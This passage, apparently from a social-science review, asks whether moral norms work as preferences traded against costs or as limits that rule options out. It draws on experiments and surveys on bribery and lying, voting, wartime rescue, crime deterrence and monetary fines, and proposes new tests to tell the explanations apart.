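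In each task, a substantial minority refused to choose the option with the better result, but they were not the same people each time. Almost nobody refused in five or six tasks. About 10% refused in at least four, 50% in two or three, 27% in one and 10% in none. If the six choices were unrelated, the refusal rates in the table would produce corresponding figures of about 9%, 55%, 28% and 9%. Knowing that someone refused to lie for a good cause therefore helps very little in predicting whether she would refuse to pay a bribe for one.

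The correlations between tasks were correspondingly weak. The highest of the fifteen, between the bribe and the statement, was 0.19, and eleven were between −0.09 and 0.06. The same people were much more consistent in ordinary games of sharing and trust, where the correlations between how much they gave in a dictator game and their behaviour in the other games ranged from 0.20 to 0.65.

### Noise, separate norms or changing frames

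Careless answers would weaken any correlation, so Bénabou and colleagues checked for them. They gave another 122 people versions of the tasks in which the decent act also had the better result. Between 88% and 96% chose it, so most people understood the tasks. Participants also answered the traditional trolley problem, with a runaway train, in a separate session a week apart from the tuberculosis task, and the two answers correlated at 0.50.

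That figure gives a rough estimate of the noise. If every task measured a stable attitude with a reliability of 0.5, the true correlations between attitudes would be about twice the observed ones. The correlation of 0.19 would rise to a moderate 0.38, but most of the others would still be close to zero. Noise can therefore explain part of the inconsistency, but probably not most of it.

A more serious doubt is that the tasks may not measure what their names suggest. The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes expert evaluations of research, asked the economists David Hugh-Jones and Valerio Capraro to assess the paper. Both praised it, giving it 70 and 85 out of 100, but had reservations about the conclusions. Capraro thinks the trolley task may misrepresent Kant's categorical imperative, since moving a donation does not use the first patient as a means of saving the others. David Reinstein,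 who summarised the evaluations, doubts that a 2-euro payment to another participant resembles bribing an official, and compares the lie to bluffing at poker. Henkel replied that he and his co-authors would use the reports to improve a new version they were preparing.

On the background view, Reinstein's complaint partly explains the result. If a participant sees the bribe task as a puzzle about getting the most money to sick children, her norm against bribery never becomes active, however firmly she holds it. Another participant may see the same task as extortion. The researchers suggest a similar explanation, that people have only weak prior views about what they ought to prefer in such conflicts, so small cues can sway them.

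But the results fit another account just as well. Capraro points out that there are many deontological rules, and a person who does not follow all of them may still be consistent about each one. Someone may care a great deal about lying and very little about what she declares on an anonymous form. In terms of the utility function he developed with Perc, she finds some of these acts much more wrong than others, and she need not change from one situation to the next.

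To choose between these accounts, researchers would have to test the same norm in the same people more than once, under different descriptions. The little evidence of this kind favours separate norms. People's answers to the two trolley problems agreed fairly well, although the problems describe very different scenes. Gächter and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people could earn more by ignoring a rule about which bucket to put balls into. A month later, the same people were about as likely to obey the rule as before. But neither experiment was designed to make people see the situation as a different kind of occasion, which is the change that matters most to Esser and Kroneberg.

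The inconsistency is more damaging to the idea that each person has a single degree of respect for norms. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov used waiting at red lights to measure such a trait, and found that it predicted giving and cooperation. Bénabou and colleagues used the same task, but found that waiting had a correlation of only 0.11 with giving in the dictator game, 0.03 with contributions to a common pool, and zero with refusing to lie.

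## Whether costs stop mattering when a norm is strong

It makes sense to study one norm at a time, because whether someone waits at a red light hardly predicts whether she will lie. Researchers can measure how strongly each person holds the norm and then see whether costs and benefits still affect those who hold it most strongly. If the norm is one preference among others, a larger gain from breaking it should make everyone at least slightly more likely to do so. If the norm is a constraint, or keeps people from even thinking of breaking it, a larger gain should make no difference to those who hold it firmly, though it should still affect everyone else.

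### Shoplifting and tax fraud in Dresden

In the winter of 2005–06, 2,130 adults in Dresden answered an anonymous questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they would be willing to shoplift or cheat on their taxes in future. *On shoplifting and tax fraud* (Kroneberg, Heintze and Mehlkop, 2008) used the answers to compare the narrow and wide versions of rational-choice theory with a third theory, which combines Kroneberg's model with Wikström's moral filter. This third theory holds that people with a strong norm do not weigh the gain from a crime against the penalty.

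Someone who calculates should care more about the size of a fine when she is more likely to have to pay it. A fine of 1,000 euros costs 10 euros on average if the chance of detection is 1%, but 500 euros if it is 50%. This pattern is better evidence of calculation than a dislike of fines alone. Kroneberg, Heintze and Mehlkop (2010), in *The interplay of moral norms and instrumental incentives in crime causation*, found such calculation only among respondents who did not feel bound by moral norms. Incentives were irrelevant to those who had strongly internalised the norm, unless they also accepted excuses for breaking it. A taxpayer's excuse might be that the government wastes the money anyway.

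If the finding is right, an average effect can mislead. Suppose a higher risk of detection makes half the population 20 percentage points less likely to steal and has no effect on the other half. The average effect is a fall of 10 points, but no individual's likelihood of stealing falls by that amount.

The role of excuses fits more than one account. An excuse may stop the norm from applying to the situation, as Kroneberg's model allows, or it may only lower the moral cost of cheating, as an economist would expect.

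### When a strong preference looks like a limit

The lack of response among strongly bound people has a simpler possible explanation. Suppose everyone adds up the incentive and the moral cost. In a logit model, which researchers often use for yes-or-no choices, the probability that a person breaks the norm is

1/(1 + e^−(*b* − *m*)),

where *b* is the incentive and *m* is her moral cost in the same units. Because unmeasured influences also affect the choice, the probability rises along an S-shaped curve. A small change can tip someone who is undecided but has little effect on someone who is nearly certain to refuse.

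| Incentive | No moral cost | Moral cost of 5 | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 1 | 73% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 3 | 95% | 12% | 0% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% | 0% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 88% | 0% |

The first extra unit of incentive adds 23 percentage points for the person with no moral cost and about one point for the person with a moral cost of 5, although both give it the same weight. A researcher would need about 1,500 people at each incentive level to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller change at the usual 5% significance level, but fewer than 70 to detect the larger one. A survey could therefore easily find a significant effect among people weakly bound by the norm and none among people strongly bound by it, even if both groups weighed costs.

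One solution is to compare odds instead of percentages. The odds are the probability of breaking the norm divided by the probability of keeping it. In this model an extra unit of incentive multiplies everyone's odds by about 2.7, whatever their moral cost. If the odds rise by a smaller factor among people strongly bound by the norm, those people are not simply adding the incentive and the moral cost together.

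But a few bad answers can distort this comparison. Suppose 2% of respondents say they would break the norm regardless of what they would really do, perhaps because they ticked the wrong box. When the incentive rises from 0 to 1, the odds of breaking the norm appear to rise about 2.7 times in the unbound group but only 1.4 times in the strongly bound group, because most of the "would break" answers in that group are careless ones. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that the incentive affects the two groups differently.

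### Why dutiful people vote

The studies of voting compare the groups in this stricter way. Voting has puzzled rational-choice theorists since Anthony Downs published *An Economic Theory of Democracy* in 1957. In his model, voting is worth

*p*B − C,

where B is what the victory of her preferred party is worth to the voter, *p* is the chance that her vote decides the election, and C is the cost of voting in time and trouble. If *p* is one in ten million and victory is worth 10,000 euros to her, *p*B is a tenth of a cent. Even a short walk to the polling station should keep her at home, yet in most democracies a majority of people vote in national elections.

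In 1968 William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term, D, for satisfactions that do not depend on who wins, such as doing one's duty as a citizen:

*p*B − C + D.

This makes civic duty an end that people weigh against the cost. It implies that a given increase in cost lowers the value of voting by the same amount for everyone, however dutiful they are.

Kroneberg (2017) tests this implication with two surveys in *Voter Participation in Democracies*, a translated chapter of his book on frame selection. The first covered 1,002 eligible voters in the week before the 1995 state election in North Rhine-Westphalia, and about 73% of them again afterwards. The second followed 989 students at two Canadian universities around the 1993 federal election. Because people may call voting a duty without feeling bound by it, Kroneberg used several measures of the norm. The German respondents also said whether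 not voting would give them a bad conscience and whether it would be out of character. The students said whether they would feel guilty if they didn't vote, whether voting mattered even if their party had no chance, and whether democracy depended on most people voting.

Kroneberg measured effects in standard deviations of the underlying tendency to vote, comparing people at the lowest and highest values of each incentive. Among the students, thinking that voting was very costly lowered the tendency by 0.93, and caring a great deal about the result raised it by 0.66. Among the Germans, identifying with a party seemed to have almost no effect on the intention to vote (0.10), but the effect was 0.48 among those with a weak voting norm.

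He estimated eleven such effects, covering the Germans' intentions and both groups' later reports of whether they had voted. Eight were statistically significant at the 10% level among people with a weak norm, and none was significant where the norm was strongest. Letting the effects vary with the norm significantly improved the fit in all three analyses. This is evidence against a formula that simply adds duty to the other incentives, but it does not show that the incentives had no effect on the most dutiful people. The largest effect in that group was about a third of a standard deviation, slightly more than the average effect of a close race on the students.

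Other studies that Kroneberg reviews mostly agree with his. Stephen Knack combined American election surveys from the 1980s with weather records and found that bad weather reduced turnout only among people with a weak sense of civic duty. This is useful evidence because the weather does not depend on what voters think of it. But in a study of the 2002 German election, Harald Schoen and Jürgen Falter found that political preferences and interest still had a significant, though smaller, effect on turnout among people with a strong norm.

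Money also has a clear effect on turnout in some settings. Meya, Poutvaara and Schwager (2020), in *Pocketbook Voting, Social Preferences, and Expressive Motives in Referenda*, studied votes on whether university students should collectively buy discounted tickets for public transport and cultural events. They calculated what each ticket was worth to a student from records of individual usage, and found that this value strongly influenced both whether and how students voted. Altruistic or expressive motives were decisive for a significant minority. Perhaps few students feel a civic duty to vote on such tickets, so the result does not contradict Kroneberg's.

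### What people say about their votes

A more serious problem for the German study is that many people misreport whether they voted. After the election, 88.8% of re-interviewed respondents said they had voted, but official turnout was 64.1%. Part of the gap arises because non-voters are less likely to answer surveys, and the rest because some people falsely claim to have voted.

People who feel a strong duty to vote have the most reason to say they voted when they didn't, and this alone could make it look as if costs don't affect their turnout. Suppose that 90 out of 100 dutiful people vote when it is easy, and 80 when it is hard. If nine in ten of those who stay at home say they voted, 99 will report voting in the first case and 98 in the second. The survey will show a drop of one point instead of ten.

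Kroneberg considers a related objection, that people who vote may adopt the norm afterwards to explain their behaviour. He replies that he measured the norm before the election, and that anyone who dismisses it as a rationalisation has to explain why incentives matter less to people who hold it strongly. This answers the objection, but misreporting would also make incentives appear to matter less to people who report a strong norm.

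### A lecture that changed the question

The Canadian data also include an experiment by André Blais and Robert Young. About two weeks before the election, students in some classes heard a 10- to 12-minute talk on Downs's model, including the point that a single vote almost never decides the result. After adjusting for other differences between the groups, the talk reduced reported turnout by about 7 percentage points.

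Blais and Young found that the talk hardly changed what students thought about the benefits of voting or the chance of deciding the result. It made voting seem somewhat more costly, but this explained only a small part of the drop. The talk also weakened students' sense of duty, which accounted for about 3.5 points of the drop. Blais and Young suggest that some students had never weighed the costs and benefits of voting, and began to question their duty once they heard voting described that way. This fits the view that a norm works as a background condition. But the students may simply have come to care less about their duty, which a theorist could represent as a lower D.

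Kroneberg predicted that the talk would have the least effect on students who had a stable reason for their norm. The talk lowered the estimated probability of voting by about 26 percentage points among students who had voted in a referendum the year before but did not hold a stable belief that democracy depends on most people voting. Among previous voters who did hold that belief, the probability rose to nearly 100%.

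The first result supports Kroneberg better than the second. He counted a belief as stable only if the student still held it after the talk. Students who kept it despite hearing an argument against voting were probably more committed than those in the other classes, who had not been challenged. They might have voted more often even if the talk had no effect on them. The analysis also uses only 479 students, and the combined effect of the talk, past voting and the belief was significant only at the 10% level until Kroneberg took the strength of the norm into account.

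### Risking one's life

Voting usually costs little, so it may not be surprising that dutiful people ignore the cost. But people who hid Jews during the Second World War risked their lives. Kroneberg and colleagues examined these rescues in the same 2010 paper as voting, and found that strong feelings of social responsibility led people to disregard the risks of helping.

This finding counts for more than the voting results because the danger was so great. Even someone with a strong preference for helping might hesitate as the risk of death increased. But evidence about rescuers' motives comes largely from their own accounts, often given decades later. The best-known interviews, published by Samuel and Pearl Oliner in 1988, covered 406 rescuers and 126 people who had not rescued Jews. A woman who hid a family may remember that she had no choice, even if she lay awake at the time wondering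 whether to send them away. Such data also leave out rescuers whom the Germans killed, including some who took the greatest risks.

Whether someone helped also depended on what she could do. Gross (1994), in *Jewish Rescue in Holland and France during the Second World War*, collected data on 174 rescuers and found that their motives explained rescue only weakly, while organisation, material support and social networks mattered more. Someone in a network of helpers might have had food, false papers and somewhere to send people if the police came. If people with a strong sense of responsibility were more likely to belong to such networks, a study that measured only the general danger would make them seem more indifferent to risk than they were.

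*Norms or rationality* (Kroneberg, Stocké and Yaish 2006), an earlier version of the rescue study, also examined the choice between types of secondary school. It found that high educational aspirations led people to disregard the chances of completing the more demanding type. Wanting a child to do well at school is not usually a moral norm, so if a strong aspiration can make people ignore their chances, ignoring costs is not unique to moral norms.

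### Tests of the moral filter

Criminologists have made similar comparisons to test Wikström's claim that a moral filter determines whether people see a crime as an option. Before 2016, some studies found that the expected costs of crime mattered only to people with weak moral convictions, while others found that they mattered to people with strong ones.

In *Social Mechanisms in Norm-relevant Situations*, Eifler (2016) analysed answers from 1,173 Leipzig residents who imagined walking through a crowded shopping street and seeing a banknote fall from a well-dressed man's pocket. In one version, the note was worth 10 euros and nobody else seemed to have noticed. In the other, it was worth 100 euros and other people might have seen it fall.

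Eifler first asked whether one might feel tempted to keep the note, and about half the respondents agreed. People with stronger moral convictions agreed less often, which is consistent with a moral filter, although the question was about what "one" might feel and not about the respondent's own thoughts. Eifler then asked how likely respondents were to keep the money, how likely passers-by were to notice and demand it back, and how unpleasant that would be. These expected costs had less influence on people with strong convictions, but they still had some.

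Two features of the study make even this result uncertain. Eifler meant to analyse the second question only for those who saw a temptation, about 570 people, but the regressions include about 1,100, so they seem to include many people whom the filter should have stopped. The question about passers-by may have measured expected shame as well as fear of getting caught, as Eifler acknowledges, so part of the "cost" may itself be moral.

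Recent studies give the theory more support, with some exceptions. Hirtenlehner and Leitgöb (2024), in *Deterrence Perceptions, Self-Control Ability and the Moral Filter*, used adolescents' own reports of shoplifting and found that the perceived risk of getting caught was more closely related to shoplifting among those with poor self-control, but mainly if their moral filter was weak. Rennó Santos and Cochran (2025), in *The Role of Morality in Individuals’ Willingness to Offend*, varied the circumstances of imaginary crimes. This affected how willing people with weak moral beliefs were to offend, while people with strong beliefs were less willing whatever the circumstances.

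The theory did less well in China. In *Morality–Environment Interactions and Youth Crime*, Xun, Roman and colleagues followed 716 adolescents in the United Kingdom and 588 in China over three years. In the British sample, surroundings that encourage crime were more strongly associated with offending among those with weaker moral rules. In the Chinese sample, the effects of moral rules and surroundings were weaker and less consistent. The study examined young people's surroundings rather than the costs and benefits of particular crimes, so it tests the wider theory more than the claim about incentives.

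Herman and Pogarsky (2024), in *Moral salience situational moral evaluations and criminal choice*, question how researchers measure morality. Surveys often ask how wrong it is to take something that belongs to someone else, without describing any circumstances. But a person may strongly condemn theft in general and still see little wrong with keeping a banknote that a rich man dropped. If that person keeps it, a researcher may conclude that the money outweighed a strong norm, when the person didn't think a strong norm applied.

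### Norms that are cheap to follow

A different theory, the low-cost hypothesis, predicts that norms have little influence when much is at stake. The sociologists Andreas Diekmann and Peter Preisendörfer developed it to explain why people who care about the environment often recycle but still drive. They argued that people act on their moral convictions mainly when doing so requires little sacrifice, and pay more attention to consequences as the sacrifice grows.

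The low-cost hypothesis and the moral filter theory make similar predictions when stakes are low, but differ about people with strong norms who face high costs. The low-cost hypothesis predicts that these people will respond to the costs, while the filter theory predicts that they will not notice the forbidden option. In Eifler's study, when 100 euros were at stake and there were possible witnesses, expected costs had a significant effect that weakened as moral convictions grew stronger, which fits the filter theory better. With 10 euros and no apparent witnesses, convictions had a significant effect but expected costs did not, as both theories predict. However, the estimates for the two situations are too imprecise to show that the effect of costs differed between them, and Eifler thinks respondents may have seen the situations as similar.

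An ordinary weighing of costs can also produce the low-cost pattern. In the logit model, two people with moral costs of 0 and 2 break the norm 73% and 27% of the time when the incentive to break it is 1, a difference of 46 percentage points. When the incentive is 6, both break it at least 98% of the time, and the difference is less than 2 points. Their moral costs haven't changed, but the larger incentive far outweighs both. So evidence that norms matter less when stakes are high doesn't show that people have switched to a different way of deciding.

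### When money makes people less willing

In the logit model, a reward can have a very small effect, but it can never make people less likely to do what it rewards. Some experiments have found that rewards can do this. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss region whether they would accept a nuclear waste facility in their community, and 50.8% said yes. When the researchers added that residents would receive yearly compensation, only 24.6% said yes. They then offered more to people who had refused, and only one person changed their mind.

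Psychologists call a value sacred if people refuse to trade it for money or other ordinary goods. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) showed hypothetical peace agreements to Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Each agreement required the respondent's side to give up something important, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Some versions added a material benefit, such as money or the promise of a life free of violence. Among people who regarded what they would lose as sacred, the added benefit increased anger and support for violence. These people were less opposed to an agreement if the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

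The respondents were therefore willing to consider some reasons for an agreement but not others, much as Raz's exclusionary reasons would require. But a theorist who treats norms as preferences can also explain their responses. Giving up land for peace and selling it may be two different acts, and people may find the second much worse. Offering money then adds a moral objection that outweighs the value of the money. The respondents also lost nothing by refusing an imaginary agreement, so their anger may not predict what they would do about a real one.

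A small penalty can backfire in a similar way. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those six rose and settled at about twice the original level. When the centres dropped the fine after about three months, lateness stayed high.

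One explanation is that parents began to see lateness as a service they could buy. Suppose that guilt about making a teacher wait had deterred a parent as much as a charge of 15 shekels would. If the 10-shekel fine removed the guilt, being late now cost her only 10. On this account, lateness should have risen again when the fine ended, because she then faced neither the fine nor the guilt. It did not, so the account is at best incomplete. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents learned from the fine that a centre would respond to repeated lateness with nothing worse than a 10-shekel charge.

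These experiments count against models in which the moral cost stays fixed while the incentive changes. They do not show that people ignore costs, since a fine of 1,000 shekels would presumably have made most parents arrive on time.

### A test that would separate the explanations

The most useful change would be to test people strongly bound by a norm over a much wider range of incentives. In the logit table, a person with a moral cost of 5 is hard to distinguish from someone under a strict limit when the incentive is 1, but breaks the norm half the time when it is 5. Researchers could measure people's norms some weeks in advance, then randomly assign them incentives from very small to very large. Paying people to steal would be unethical, but researchers could pay them to misreport private die rolls, perhaps in a country where the research budget could fund incentives worth several weeks'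 wages. Asking for many rolls would let researchers detect lying without watching any single roll.

The researchers should also include a strong nonmoral preference, such as a reluctance to eat insects. They could match people who are unlikely to lie for a small reward with people who are equally unlikely to eat an insect for one, and then raise both rewards. If the two groups start accepting at the same rate, the norm behaves like any other strong preference. If the people who refuse to lie keep refusing at much higher rewards, the norm does more than make lying less attractive, at least for sums of that size.

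To distinguish a limit from a background condition, researchers also need to know whether people considered the forbidden option. Brauer and Tittle (2017), in *When Crime is not an Option*, used interviews with 573 adults in Bangladesh to examine whether morality keeps people from contemplating crimes at all. Sattler, van Veen and colleagues (2022), in *An experimental test of Situational Action Theory of crime causation*, varied the moral context and deterrence in scenarios they gave to 3,088 people in Germany, and examined both how people perceive a crime and how they choose. In the die-roll experiment, researchers could remind half the participants that nobody can check the result. If the reminder makes strongly bound people start to lie at the same pay, lying had probably not occurred to them before. If they keep reporting honestly however high the pay, the norm is working as a limit.

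Researchers could run a good test on voting without large payments. They could measure people's sense of civic duty before an election, then use official records to compare turnout among people whose polling station had moved farther away with turnout among similar people whose station had not moved. Official records are needed because dutiful people who did not vote might say they had, which would hide an effect of cost.
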